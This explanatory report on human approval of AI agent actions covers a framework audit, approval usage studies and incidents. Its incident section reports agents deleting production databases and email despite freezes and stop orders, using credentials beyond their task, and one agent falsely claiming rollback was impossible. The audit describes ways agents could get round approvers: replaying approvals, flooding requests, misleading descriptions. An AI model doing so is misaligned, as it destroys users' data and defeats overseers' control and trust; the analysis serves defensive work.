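Usage data and tests with people are needed to find out whether approvers pay attention. An auditor who has only the record should report only what it shows, for example that at 13:58:09 the finance officer's key signed a payment of €12,400 to the account ending 4471, after the approval system had sent those details to the officer's phone.

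## Tests of the approval step in ten agent frameworks

Most developers use their agent framework's built-in approval gate, which pauses the run, waits for a decision and then continues. In an October 2026 audit of ten frameworks, Kodathala and colleagues, who also designed ASU, tested what this pause guarantees when developers add nothing to it.

### How the audit worked

The ten frameworks were the OpenAI Agents SDK, LangGraph, Google's ADK, Agno, Pydantic AI, CrewAI, AutoGen AgentChat, smolagents, the Python software for MCP, and OpenClaw. CrewAI and AutoGen each have a general way to ask a person for input and a separate approval gate, so the researchers assessed both. Smolagents has no built-in approval step, so there was nothing to assess.

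For each framework except OpenClaw, the researchers wrote a test program and ran it in its own isolated environment. A *stub model*, a small program that returns prepared answers, replaced the language model. This removed the variation between runs that makes agents hard to test, so any difference in the results came from the frameworks. OpenClaw needs a real model to run, so the researchers only read its released code.

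The audit left out Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor, which it classed as proprietary. Manual test procedures were written for these three but not run, so the audit contains no evidence about them.

The researchers reached 32 verdicts by reading code or documentation rather than by measurement, and they excluded these from their counts. These include all the verdicts on how a framework displays a request and on whether outsiders can verify its records. They also excluded the question of whether an approval is out of the agent's reach, because the answer was settled in advance. Any approval code that runs in the same process as the agent fails under their definition.

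The researchers chose the criteria themselves, and their own design meets nearly all of them. But they published the test programs, so a framework's maker can rerun them and dispute a result.

### Results by property

The table contains only the measured results. "Until rollback" means that an approval worked only once until the researchers returned the run to an earlier saved state, after which it worked again.

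| Framework | Version | Executes only the approved action | Single use | Limits requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 0.23.1 | yes | until rollback | no |
| LangGraph | 1.2.15 | no | until rollback | no |
| Google ADK | 2.12.0 | in part | until rollback | no |
| Agno | 3.1.3 | no | until rollback | no |
| Pydantic AI | 2.56.0 | no | until rollback | no |
| CrewAI, approval gate | 1.15.27 | no | yes | not tested |
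| AutoGen, approval gate | 0.7.5 | yes | yes | not tested |
| AutoGen, general input | 0.7.5 | not applicable | not applicable | no |
| MCP Python SDK | 2.3.0 | yes | not applicable | no |

The researchers could measure the link between the approval and the executed action in eight mechanisms. Three kept the link, one partly kept it and four did not. They tested two levels of access to a paused run, and Google's ADK kept the link only at the lower level of access. They rated CrewAI's gap as low severity. If the invoice pipeline lost this link, the finance officer would approve €12,400 to the account ending 4471 and the framework would then make a different payment.

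A pause can be reliable in other ways and still lack this link. LangChain's *Human-in-the-Loop* describes LangGraph's pause as durable because a user can refresh the page without losing it. This keeps the invoice from getting lost while it waits for the officer, but it doesn't guarantee that the payment stays the same.

Existing designs show that the link is achievable. Kodathala and colleagues also tested Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a standard for purchases by agents, and the approval system in Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit. The payments protocol rejected all their attempts to alter a payment the user had signed for. Kodathala and colleagues called Microsoft's system the strongest outside design they tested, although it relied on the surrounding software to limit the number of requests.

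Approvals were less reliably single-use than they first appeared. In five of the seven mechanisms where the researchers could measure this, the run's own state held the only record that an approval had been used, so restoring an earlier state made the approval usable again. The other two, the CrewAI and AutoGen gates, require a new approval for every call. Engineers have good reasons to restore a checkpoint, such as repeating a failed step, so an approval could be reused without anyone intending harm. If the restored run sent K-88 again, the bank would not pay twice, but an email to a supplier usually has no idempotency key and would go out twice.

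None of the seven mechanisms in the last column limited the number of requests. In the five frameworks with a built-in pause, a single turn by the stub model produced 20 pending approvals. A busy agent could flood the officer with requests by accident, and a faulty or hostile one could keep asking until the officer approved a request by mistake. If an officer wrongly approves one in five requests of a certain harmful kind, the chance that at least one gets through is 49% with three requests (1 − 0.8³), and with 30 it is almost certain that one will.

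By the researchers' reading, no framework produces an approval record that a third party can verify. Agno, for example, can send an action to a designated group of approvers and record who approved it. But the company controls the database that holds the record, and the record has no signature that would let an outsider detect a change. Among frameworks whose requests have separate fields, only OpenClaw comes with a display that makes invisible characters visible and limits the length of the text. The others leave the display to the developer.

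The researchers also tested three versions of Agno, because an earlier public report had described a missing link between approval and action in versions up to 3.0.9. They found the same problem in 3.0.9, 3.0.10 and 3.1.3, the latest release at the time. Presenting the same approval twice made the action run twice in both 3.0 versions. In 3.1.3, the action ran only once unless somebody had rolled the run back.

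### The reference gateway and its proofs

The comparison system, ASU, is a gateway of about 5,600 lines of Python that receives each tool call and allows it, refuses it or asks a person to approve it, depending on the company's policy. On a laptop, it took a median of 3.5 milliseconds to process a call that needed approval and 3.4 milliseconds to check the signed answer, excluding network time and the person's time. These checks add too little delay to justify leaving them out of a framework.

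The researchers used Tamarin to check 53 statements about ASU and several weaker designs. Tamarin assumes an attacker who controls the agent completely and can open any number of sessions. All 53 verdicts matched the researchers' expectations, including the statements that they expected to be false. The main guarantees depend on different assumptions:

| Guarantee | Assumptions it needs |
|---|---|
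| One approval leads to at most one execution | none of the three below |
| A valid signature means that the approver's device signed exactly this action | only the device's owner can register its first passkey |
| A person approved this action before it ran | the same, and the display is honest, and the person decides from the trusted text and not from the agent's explanation |

When the researchers removed any one of the three assumptions, Tamarin found a case where a guarantee that relied on that assumption failed. A company that copies the design therefore has to make sure all three hold in its own offices. It can control who registers a passkey and which program produces the display, but software can't ensure that an officer reads the right box.

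The proofs cover a simplified model of the protocol, so they would not reveal a programming error in the 5,600 lines of code. The model also leaves out expiry times, so the proof that an approval works only once does not show that ASU would refuse approval A-31 after 17:00. Checking that requires an ordinary software test.

ASU's default settings also seem to suit a personal assistant better than an accounts department. They allow one pending request per session and three per approver, and they lock out a requester after three refusals. An officer with 12 invoices waiting would exceed the per-approver limit, and three justified refusals could stop the Payer altogether. A company would have to set these limits based on its own volume of approvals.

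### Who writes the text on the screen

An approval can match the executed action perfectly and still be a mistake if the text the approver read was misleading. Kodathala and colleagues tested this in an experiment that used 15 language models from nine vendors as approvers, and no people. Some companies already let models decide on routine requests, so the results are directly useful.

Each model read what the user had asked for and then a request to approve one action. There were 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones that resembled them, which the researchers call near misses. The models saw each request in three forms: the agent's own description, a display generated by trusted code from the actual call with the agent's explanation in a marked box, and the same display without the explanation. Each model completed four rounds, for a total of 6,120 decisions across all models.

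| | Agent's description | Trusted display with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 30% | 98% |
| Range across models | 13% to 52% | 90% to 100% |
| Harmless near misses refused | 0% | 16% |

Every model did better with the trusted display, but the size of the gain depends partly on how the researchers built the test. In some requests, the agent's description omitted the harmful detail, so no model could object to it. A few harmful requests had exactly the same description as harmless ones. When the description repeated a suspicious web address, the models caught 96% of the cases without the display. The experiment is strong evidence that the agent shouldn't decide what the approver sees, but 30% is not a general measure of how poorly models judge a request.

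The models were weakest, at 88%, when the trusted display contained a wrong but plausible value. A mistyped account number is a typical case. Showing the finance officer the real account number helps only if the officer has something to compare it with, such as the number in the supplier register.

Most refusals of harmless requests came from a flaw in the test material. To avoid using real content, the researchers had filled messages with labels such as "report placeholder". The trusted display showed these labels, and many models refused to send what looked like an unfinished message. Of the 103 refusals, 88 mentioned the placeholder. Without those 88, the refusal rate would have been about 2% instead of 16%. The flaw does not explain the high catch rate for harmful requests, which would still be 92% if every refusal mentioning a placeholder counted as a miss. A company also cannot apply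 the 16% to its ordinary invoices, because the researchers chose harmless requests that resembled harmful ones.

Removing the agent's explanation made almost no difference to the language models. It mattered much more in a separate simulation, in which simple programs stood in for human approvers and an agent falsely described 609 harmful actions. When the simulated approver compared the display with the task, 54% of the actions got through with the agent's description and 3% with the trusted display. When the approver always believed a visible explanation, 54% got through even with the trusted display, and hiding the explanation reduced this to 5%. Nobody knows which simulated approver a finance officer resembles more, so it is safer to hide the explanation until the officer asks for it.

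These simulations also showed that a second device added nothing measurable. A trusted display on the agent's own machine gave the same result as ASU's phone in 137 of 140 comparisons. In the other three, ASU offered an option to approve similar actions in advance, which the trusted display lacked. But the researchers never simulated an attack on the machine's display, so the results don't show whether the phone would help against one. They defend the phone because it remains outside the agent's reach if somebody takes over the machine, and because it produces a signature that an outsider can check.

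Approving similar actions in advance had mixed effects. In one scenario, it cut the success rate of harmful actions from 20% to zero for an attentive simulated approver, because ASU limited what the advance approval covered. For a careless approver, it raised the rate from 30% to 70%, because one thoughtless click also approved later actions. AWS advises companies to tie each advance approval to a specific command, form of parameters or resource, and not to offer advance approvals for high-risk operations. The simplest policy for payments above €10,000 is not to allow advance approvals.

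### Responses from the makers

Kodathala and colleagues did not contact the frameworks' maintainers before publishing, and none appears to have replied publicly by early December. The researchers expect new releases to change several results, and Agno has published many since the audit.

Releasebot's *Agno Release Notes* (2026), a copy of Agno's notes, covers the releases from 3.1.4 in mid-October to 3.2.1 on 17 November. The notes don't mention the audit or describe a fix for the gap it measured, but two releases changed approvals in related ways. Version 3.1.12 lets people answer permission requests from Claude and Codex agents in Agno's interface, and checks each decision against the exact action requested. Agno lacked this check in the audit, and the note describes it only for these outside agents. Requests from Codex agents wait 900 seconds for an answer by default. The finance officer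 in the invoice example took 1,004 seconds to decide, so that request would have expired.

Version 3.2.0 changed approvals in the chat program Slack. Double-clicking the approval button no longer runs a tool twice. By default, only the person who started a run can now approve or refuse its actions. This stops a passing colleague from approving a payment, but it is the opposite of separation of duty. If the site manager started the invoice run from Slack, they would also be its default approver. The company can add the finance officer as an approver, but the release notes describe no way to remove the site manager's right to approve.

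Agno had added other controls before the audit. *Control in-flight agent runs with approval status tracking and admin enforcement* (2026) announced in March that only authorised users could continue a paused run, and that programs could query the status of an approval. Alongside an approval mode that blocks the run, Agno offers one called "audit", which creates a log entry but does not hold the run for an administrator's decision. An auditor who searched the code for the word "approval" would find both modes.

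### From default behaviour to a careful deployment

The audit shows what a company gets if it adds only a framework's pause, but not how many companies do that. Kodathala and colleagues say developers can close several of the gaps by building the display carefully, storing each approval with a single-use number, and letting only a trusted service resume a run.

Some frameworks leave much of this to the developer. In Pydantic's *Deferred Tools*, a run ends when it needs approval. The calling program collects the decision and starts a new run with the earlier messages, so the company's own software is responsible for the request in the meantime. Microsoft's Foundry service was not in the audit, but it divides the work similarly. Its tutorial *Azure Human Approvals* (Bertram, 2026) has developers decide who may resume a run, set a time limit for unanswered requests and write the approval record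 themselves.

In the invoice pipeline, the separate executor described earlier would make some of the framework's weaknesses less serious. If the framework changed the payment after the approval, the executor would block the payment, and the company would have a delayed invoice instead of a wrong payment. The approval system should handle problems with the display and the number of requests, because the executor acts only after the officer has decided.

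The OpenAI Agents SDK did well in the audit because it kept the link between approval and action, but a company could still use it to show the officer a summary that the Payer wrote. The company also has to decide which changes to an action need a new approval, because a framework cannot determine whether, for example, a new payment reference matters to the finance department. Lecture slides from UT Austin set this decision as an exercise, in which someone approves publishing the grades of 120 students and one score then changes.

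The company can test its own version of the pipeline with a simulated bank. After one approval, the bank should receive exactly the approved payment, and only once, even if an engineer returns the run to an earlier checkpoint. After a refusal or an expired request, it should receive nothing. The engineers should check these results in the simulated bank, not in the agent's report. They should also repeat the tests whenever they upgrade the framework, since Agno's behaviour changed between two releases in the same autumn.

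## Usage data and surveys on how people approve and monitor

Most of the evidence on how people use approval gates comes from software developers, who adopted agents early. Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, showed a permission prompt by default before editing files or running commands on a developer's computer. Users approved 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval.

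Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users click through prompts by reflex. The figure alone cannot show this, because most of the commands are probably safe. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfectly attentive user would still approve 99.9% of them. The comparison with plans doesn't show it either, since a user may reject a safe plan in favor of another approach.

The 97% also excludes every action that triggered no prompt. By June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission prompts.

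Prompts are now even rarer. In August, Anthropic began to make "auto mode", in which a model checks each action instead of the user, the default. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar option that OpenAI introduced in April. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reports that only about 7% of chats in its equivalent mode interrupt the user at least once. The 97% figure therefore describes a way of working that many developers no longer use.

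### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared Claude Code users by the number of sessions they had completed. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among those with 750, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns for users with about ten sessions to around 9% for experienced users. (A turn is one stretch of work by Claude, from starting to stopping.)

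Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving each step and instead intervene when something goes wrong. The rise in interruptions fits this, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more input. Claude classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions and found that users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and because they already had enough help to continue alone in 7%. Users who interrupt are present, but they have not necessarily noticed a risky action.

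The comparison included only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so the most experienced users must have averaged about five sessions a day to reach 750 by mid-February. People who use Claude Code that heavily may have supervised it differently from the start.

Anthropic has less information about agents that other companies build on its models. It had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls, of which 73% appeared to involve a person in some way and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Human involvement was less common on the most complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest (87%). Manual checks showed that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats the human-involvement figures as upper limits. Involvement also covers much more than approval. A payment to a supplier would probably be among the 0.8% of calls classed as irreversible, so an average over all tool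 calls is a poor guide to how companies supervise payments.

### Separating human decisions from automatic ones

A company can collect approval figures for its own developers. Claude Code can export telemetry through OpenTelemetry to a store that the company chooses, separately from the operational data it sends to Anthropic. In its documentation, Anthropic describes an event called `tool_decision`, which records the tool, whether the decision was "accept" or "reject", and the source of the decision:

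| Source | What happened in an interactive session | Did a person decide on this call? |
|---|---|---|
| `config` | a setting, saved rule, permission mode or earlier session-wide permission settled it | no |
| `hook` | a program attached to Claude Code settled it | no |
| `user_temporary` | the user chose "Yes", either once or for the rest of the session | yes |
| `user_permanent` | the user chose "Yes" and saved a rule for later calls | yes |
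| `user_reject` | the user chose "No" | yes |
| `user_abort` | the user dismissed the prompt, which counts as a rejection | not clearly |

Suppose a team's log contains 1,000 decisions. Saved rules accepted 950 calls, and users accepted 48 and rejected two. Without the source field, a manager would calculate an approval rate of 99.8% and might report that people had approved 998 actions. With it, the manager can see that people decided on only 50 calls and approved 96% of them.

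The same values can mean something else when Claude Code runs inside another program or without an interactive session. In those runs, a call that matches a saved rule still has the source `user_permanent`. If a developer chooses "don't ask again" once and the rule then covers 199 more calls, an interactive session records one human approval and 199 automatic ones, while the other kind of run records 200 human approvals. Automated pipelines often run without an interactive session, so an analyst has to separate the two kinds of run before counting approvals.

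The `config` value is also too broad to show whether the call matched a developer's own rule, a company policy or a mode that skips prompts, although a separate event records each change of mode. Like OpenTelemetry's default traces, the event containing `config` omits the tool's arguments unless the company turns them on, so the record of an accepted shell command doesn't show whether it listed files or deleted them.

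### Experiments with human approvers

For its August article, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study that measured whether people notice dangerous requests. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, so the researchers knew in advance which request was dangerous. The command would not run even if the tester approved it.

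Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, although Willison, a software developer, points out that it missed the other 11%. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The experiment is better evidence of inattention than the 97% figure, because the dangerous prompt had a right answer. It may still exaggerate the problem, since the testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no code of their own to lose. The article also doesn't explain how the vendor chose when to show the dangerous prompt, so testers who had already answered 50 prompts may simply have been people who click faster. Anthropic has an interest in the result and doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the automated check blocked.

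A more widely repeated claim, that people miss about a third of risky commands, comes from a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. Kelly, who writes for the vendor Waxell, identifies the game's author as Alex Wauters. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* presents the results. *HITL Approval Patterns for AI Agent Tool Calls* (Ganglani, 2026) reports 409,000 decisions in more than 40,000 games, with a mean accuracy of 66.3%.

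Accuracy in the game counts correct decisions on both threats and safe commands, so it differs from the share of threats that players caught. About 34% of the commands were threats, so a player who approved everything would be right 66% of the time and miss every threat. If players did miss a third of the threats, an accuracy of 66.3% implies that they also blocked about a third of the safe commands. Claude Code users, by contrast, refused only 3% of all requests. Players in the game expected about a third of commands to be threats, so their miss rate should not be applied to ordinary work.

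Players missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes every file, but 35.0% of commands that misused credentials or exceeded the agent's task. A wrong account number on an invoice is more like the second kind because it doesn't look alarming.

### Pull requests merged without human review

Pull requests provide a much larger public record of approvals. A *pull request* is a proposed change to a program's code that other people can review before someone merges it into the main version. GitHub, a website where developers store and share code, records the comments, approvals and merges. Studies of agent-written pull requests reach very different results, largely because they count different things.

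Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests, both merged and unmerged. Of these, 61% had no review at all, and most of the others had comments only from AI reviewers. People took part in reviewing about 16%. This figure is low partly because of which projects the agents worked in. In projects with both agent-written and human-written pull requests, people took part in reviewing about 30% of the agent-written ones and 31% of the human-written ones.

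The definition of a human review comment is broad. A program sorted people's comments into instructions to an agent, instructions to other automated tools, and everything else, which it labelled "human review". That last group includes detailed criticism, but also "thanks" and "lgtm" ("looks good to me"). On agents' pull requests, 28% of people's comments were instructions to an agent.

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, examined only merged pull requests, in a sample of 2,860 public projects. The share of agents' merged pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% in February 2026, slightly below the 14% for people's pull requests. However, these figures count an agent's pull request as reviewed even if the only person involved was the developer who had started the agent. That developer was the only person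 involved in 40.1% of agents' pull requests, while 21.5% of people's had no human reviewer other than the author. Whether agents' work gets more or less independent review than people's depends on whether that developer counts as the author or as a reviewer.

*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) used a stricter test, counting only approvals from accounts other than the author's. In five projects, 35% of 1,059 agent-written pull requests and 53% of 953 human-written ones had such an approval. Among pull requests without one, developers merged 12% of the agent-written ones and 61% of the human-written ones, usually because the human author pressed the merge button. These rates imply that about 19% of merged agent pull requests had no outside approval, compared with 36% of merged human ones.

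Developers may review agents' work less carefully over time, though recent data do not show that they merge it with less review than their own. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests during 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Approval of people's pull requests fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

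Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, where reviewers inspect less after many good experiences. The drop in comments is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because reviewers usually have less to comment on when they approve a change. The agents were also updated during 2025, and the study did not measure code quality. If the code improved, it was reasonable to approve more of it.

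All these studies assume that a person controls the account that approves. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) shows how this assumption failed at Bashi AI, a London startup where Manji is technical lead. From 3 to 16 October, all 263 merges into the main code, excluding routine bot updates, had an approval from an account other than the code author's. For 71 of them, the only valid approval came from an agent using Manji's account. He had made some of these decisions himself and left others to the agents, but kept no record of which. GitHub displayed all 71 as ordinary approvals by Manji, so a study that relied on account names would have counted them as human.

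### What reviewers and practitioners report

Manji also asked the company's two software engineers how they reviewed changes. When asked to rate on a five-point scale whether they had read and understood every changed line, they answered 3 and 4. One had agents read each change, run the tests and draft the review, then checked the agents' findings and made the decision. Both found review most valuable when they tested a change against something outside its text, such as real data or boundary values. Two people answering their technical lead's questions cannot represent developers in general, but their answers show that a single recorded approval can involve a lot of work.

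One answer also shows that an approval record can omit the approver's conditions. The same engineer had approved two pull requests on the condition that somebody first correct a figure. GitHub has no conditional approval, so it recorded both as ordinary approvals, and the changes were merged without the correction. Similarly, if the finance officer in the invoice example wrote "approved, but check the account number first", a system that read only the word "approved" would pay the invoice immediately.

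Pan and colleagues surveyed a wider group of practitioners in 2025. Anthropic summarises their work as finding that agents in production tend to be simple and supervised by people. Agarwal and colleagues analysed 3,100 public articles and discussion threads on code review. The writers disagreed about whether agents improve or weaken code review, and Agarwal and colleagues theorise that the effect depends on the reviewers' expertise and how the team organises the work. They caution that such texts over-represent vocal early adopters and software vendors, and that language models may have written some of them.

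### Telling considered approval from reflex

A company's own logs can help it judge whether its approvers are paying attention. Four measures are fairly easy to calculate, but each can mislead:

| Measure | Possible sign of reflex | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Time from display to decision | most approvals take less time than reading the request | a long time may mean that the approver was away, and a short one that they had read the invoice earlier |
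| Approval rate by risk | risky and routine requests get the same rate | a high rate is correct if the risky requests are sound |
| Requests per hour | refusals disappear as the number of requests grows | a heavy load makes fatigue more likely but doesn't prove it |
| Later reversals | colleagues often have to undo what this person approved | it includes only errors that somebody noticed, perhaps weeks later |

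The first measure should start when the request is displayed, not when it is sent. In the invoice run, almost 17 minutes passed between the request and the approval, but if the officer opened the request four seconds before approving it, they had only four seconds to read it. Claude Code's traces have the same problem. According to the telemetry documentation, the `blocked_on_user` span records how long the agent waited for a decision, including any time the user spent away from the screen. The reviewers whom Yu and colleagues followed took a median of 3.9 hours to respond in their earlier reviews and 13.5 hours in their later ones, probably because their queues were longer and not because they took more care. An approval system should record the display time separately.

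Approval rates by risk level are informative only over many decisions. Suppose the officer receives 40 high-risk requests in a month and 5% of such requests are faulty. A perfectly careful officer would refuse two on average, but would have nothing to refuse in about 13% of months. One month without refusals is therefore weak evidence of carelessness. The company also has to assign risk levels by a fixed rule before the officer decides. If it labels requests as risky only after something has gone wrong, the officer's approvals of risky requests will all look careless.

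When measuring requests per hour, it may help to count how many requests an approver has already answered that day, given the decline Anthropic measured after 50 prompts. The count should exclude calls that a saved rule accepted, because they required no attention.

The wording of reviews may also signal habituation. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) trained a small model to detect it from gradual changes in a reviewer's language. The model reached an F1 score of 0.74, where 1 would mean no missed cases and no false alarms, compared with 0.59 for standard text measures. That score might justify talking to a reviewer, but not accusing them. The method also requires written comments, so it can't assess an officer who only clicks a button.

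Planted requests test more directly whether the officer catches faults. The company could occasionally send the officer a false invoice with a known fault, such as an account number that differs from the supplier register, and have the executor block the payment whatever the officer decides. If the officer caught 12 of 20 such requests, the catch rate would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 36% to 81%. However, officers who know about the tests may become more careful, and frequent tests would make faults seem as common as they were in the browser game.

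### What usage data and self-reports cannot show

Usage data rarely show what caused a difference. Anthropic examined real Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own modes and tasks, and people who approve by hand may do so because their work is riskier. A model also graded the harm. The data cannot show how many harmful actions approval prompts prevented by leading developers to write clearer instructions beforehand.

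These figures are also hard to apply outside programming. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample, and finance for no more than a few per cent. Developers can usually test a change and undo it, whereas a finance officer often can't recover a payment. None of these studies tested finance officers, who might be more careful for that reason or might tire just as quickly.

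Self-reports have a different limitation, because people can't report a danger they didn't notice. A tester who approved the dangerous command without reading it might sincerely describe the session as uneventful. Approvers may also be reluctant to tell an employer that they approve requests without reading them.

Even good data about an approver's habits cannot show whether the approver checked a particular request. If the finance officer catches 90% of planted faults, a company has reason to trust the officer's approvals as a group, but it still doesn't know whether the officer read the account number before signing approval A-31.

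## Incidents in which approvals or records were missing

When an agent does damage, news reports often describe it as acting "without approval". That phrase can cover several different faults, each with its own remedy:

| Failure | Example in the invoice pipeline | What an investigator would find | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval required | the policy doesn't cover refunds, so the Payer sends one without asking | a payment that broke no rule | a new rule |
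| Approval required but not enforced | the rule exists only in the Payer's instructions, and the Payer ignores it | a rule and a payment, but no approval | a check outside the agent |
| Approval from the wrong person | the site manager approves their own order | an approval from someone without authority | a list of authorised people, checked before payment |
| Approval that nobody can show | the officer agrees by telephone | a payment and somebody's memory of a call | a signed record |

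Five incidents between July 2025 and April 2026 have enough public documentation to compare. In each, the company or a person directly involved confirmed the main facts. Each incident involved only one agent, so the five are better evidence about approval gates than about messages between agents.

### A code freeze that Replit could not enforce

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from Replit, whose customers create software by describing it in words. He had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the live system. According to SaaStr, the agent then deleted the production database, which contained records on 1,206 executives and almost 1,200 companies. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

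Lemkin had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. But Replit had no way to enforce a freeze, so the agent still had permission to delete data. SaaStr also hadn't realised that the test version of its app used the same database as the live one.

There were two kinds of record, the chat with the agent and the checkpoints that Replit saved automatically. In the chat, parts of which Lemkin posted online, the agent wrote that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. This was false, and Lemkin recovered the data. The Stack points out that Replit's introductory guide already described a rollback that included database changes. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to that documentation.

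Lemkin therefore had a working backup but relied on the agent to tell him about it. A list of restore points directly from Replit would have shortened the crisis. To prevent the deletion, Replit would have had to hold the command until Lemkin approved it.

The agent also wrote that it had "panicked" after some database queries returned no results, and several reports give this as the cause. Like the Checker's stated reasons for accepting an invoice, this explanation may be wrong. The database's log would be better evidence of which commands ran and when, but neither company has published it.

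Replit has since separated test databases from live ones and added a mode in which the agent can only plan. SaaStr doubts that this amounts to a true freeze. According to Replit's documentation, the agent now edits the test database, and changes to its structure, such as deleted tables, reach the live database when the user publishes the app. Publishing is therefore the approval step, so users need to see which tables it will delete before they publish.

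### An instruction lost from the agent's context

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent deleted email from the inbox of Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta. She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. Yue says, in posts that Willison reproduces, that this had worked well in a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered *compaction*, in which the software replaces earlier parts of a long conversation with a summary to make room for more. During compaction, the agent lost her instruction to wait, and it began deleting email.

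The main record is the chat log, which includes timestamps and the agent's commands. Yue read it on her phone during the deletion. At 6:00 p.m. she asked what the agent was doing, and over the next three minutes she told it three times to stop. It continued, and she had to run to the computer to stop it. She needed a stop button that worked without the agent's cooperation. Better monitoring would not have helped, since she already knew what was happening.

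Yue's explanation is first-hand and plausible, but the published log doesn't include the compaction summary, so investigators can't see what text the agent was working from afterwards. With checkpoints from before and after compaction, developers could tell whether the summary had dropped the instruction or the agent had ignored an instruction it still had.

This approval was also required but not enforced, because the rule existed only as a sentence in a conversation. If the email account had let the agent only read and label messages, and a separate program had handled approved deletions, the inbox would have been protected even after the agent lost the instruction. A developer who tests an approval gate on ten invoices may never trigger compaction and so miss this failure, so at least one test should be long enough to trigger it.

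### A deletion that needed no confirmation

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. Crane, the founder, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it found that two credentials did not match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, which held live customer data. The deletion took nine seconds and used an access token from an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it also allowed deletions.

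The hosting company, Railway, confirmed the main events. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the request was properly authenticated, so Railway's API carried it out immediately. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their minds, but the API had no such delay.

This incident combined two of the failures in the table. Crane's project rules and the instructions from Cursor, the coding tool's maker, prohibited the agent from taking destructive steps unless the user asked for them. Nothing enforced those rules, and Railway required no approval.

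Railway had the deletion request, which contained a token and the volume's identifier but did not show who wanted the deletion or why. Crane had the agent's transcript. When he asked the agent to explain itself, it wrote a "confession" listing the rules it had broken, which he presents as the agent "on the record". The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises caution because some of the details come from the chatbot itself. The confession is much weaker evidence of why the agent deleted the volume than the request is of the deletion itself.

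If there had been a record of the token's purpose and Railway's servers had checked it, they could have refused to delete a volume for a token that its owner had created for domains. Crane writes that Railway's tokens had no limits of any kind. Abdelwahab replies that customers could already restrict a token to one workspace, project or environment, but admits that the page for creating tokens did not make this obvious. A narrower token might have stopped the deletion, but apart from a login method for outside apps, none of the options he lists would have restricted the token to a single kind of operation.

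Crane and Abdelwahab also give different accounts of the backups. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible, and that he had restored a three-month-old copy. Abdelwahab later reported that Railway had recovered all the data. Both accounts can be accurate, since Crane wrote before the recovery. The deletion had made the backups look unavailable on Railway's website, but Railway also keeps emergency copies elsewhere. On 1 May, Railway (2026) announced that customers now had 48 hours to undo deletions made through the programming interface.

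### Amazon's dispute with the Financial Times

In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on Amazon's cloud, failed in one region. Four unnamed people told the Financial Times that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make certain changes. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

Amazon published a rebuttal the next day, calling the event extremely limited and attributing it to "user error", specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions). It argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It did not deny that an engineer was using Kiro.

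The two explanations are partly compatible. The role made the deletion possible, and Kiro's decision led to it, if the newspaper's sources are right. Amazon has a good point that a person with the same role could have done the same damage. But a company that gives an agent an engineer's permissions is also relying on the agent's judgment to be as good as an engineer's.

The dispute involves two separate approvals. The first is from Kiro's own user. Amazon told the newspaper that Kiro requests this authorisation by default, but that this engineer had broader permissions than expected. The second is from a colleague. The engineers did not require it, although employees said that a colleague would normally give it. Amazon later made peer review mandatory for production access, which suggests that no rule had required it for this change. If a rule did exist, the system did not enforce it.

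Amazon wrote an internal postmortem but has not published it. Outsiders would learn most from the record of the engineer's session, which should show whether Kiro requested approval before deleting the environment, what text the engineer saw and which role applied. "User error" would be a fair description if the engineer approved a request that clearly described the deletion, but if Kiro never requested approval, the permissions were the main problem.

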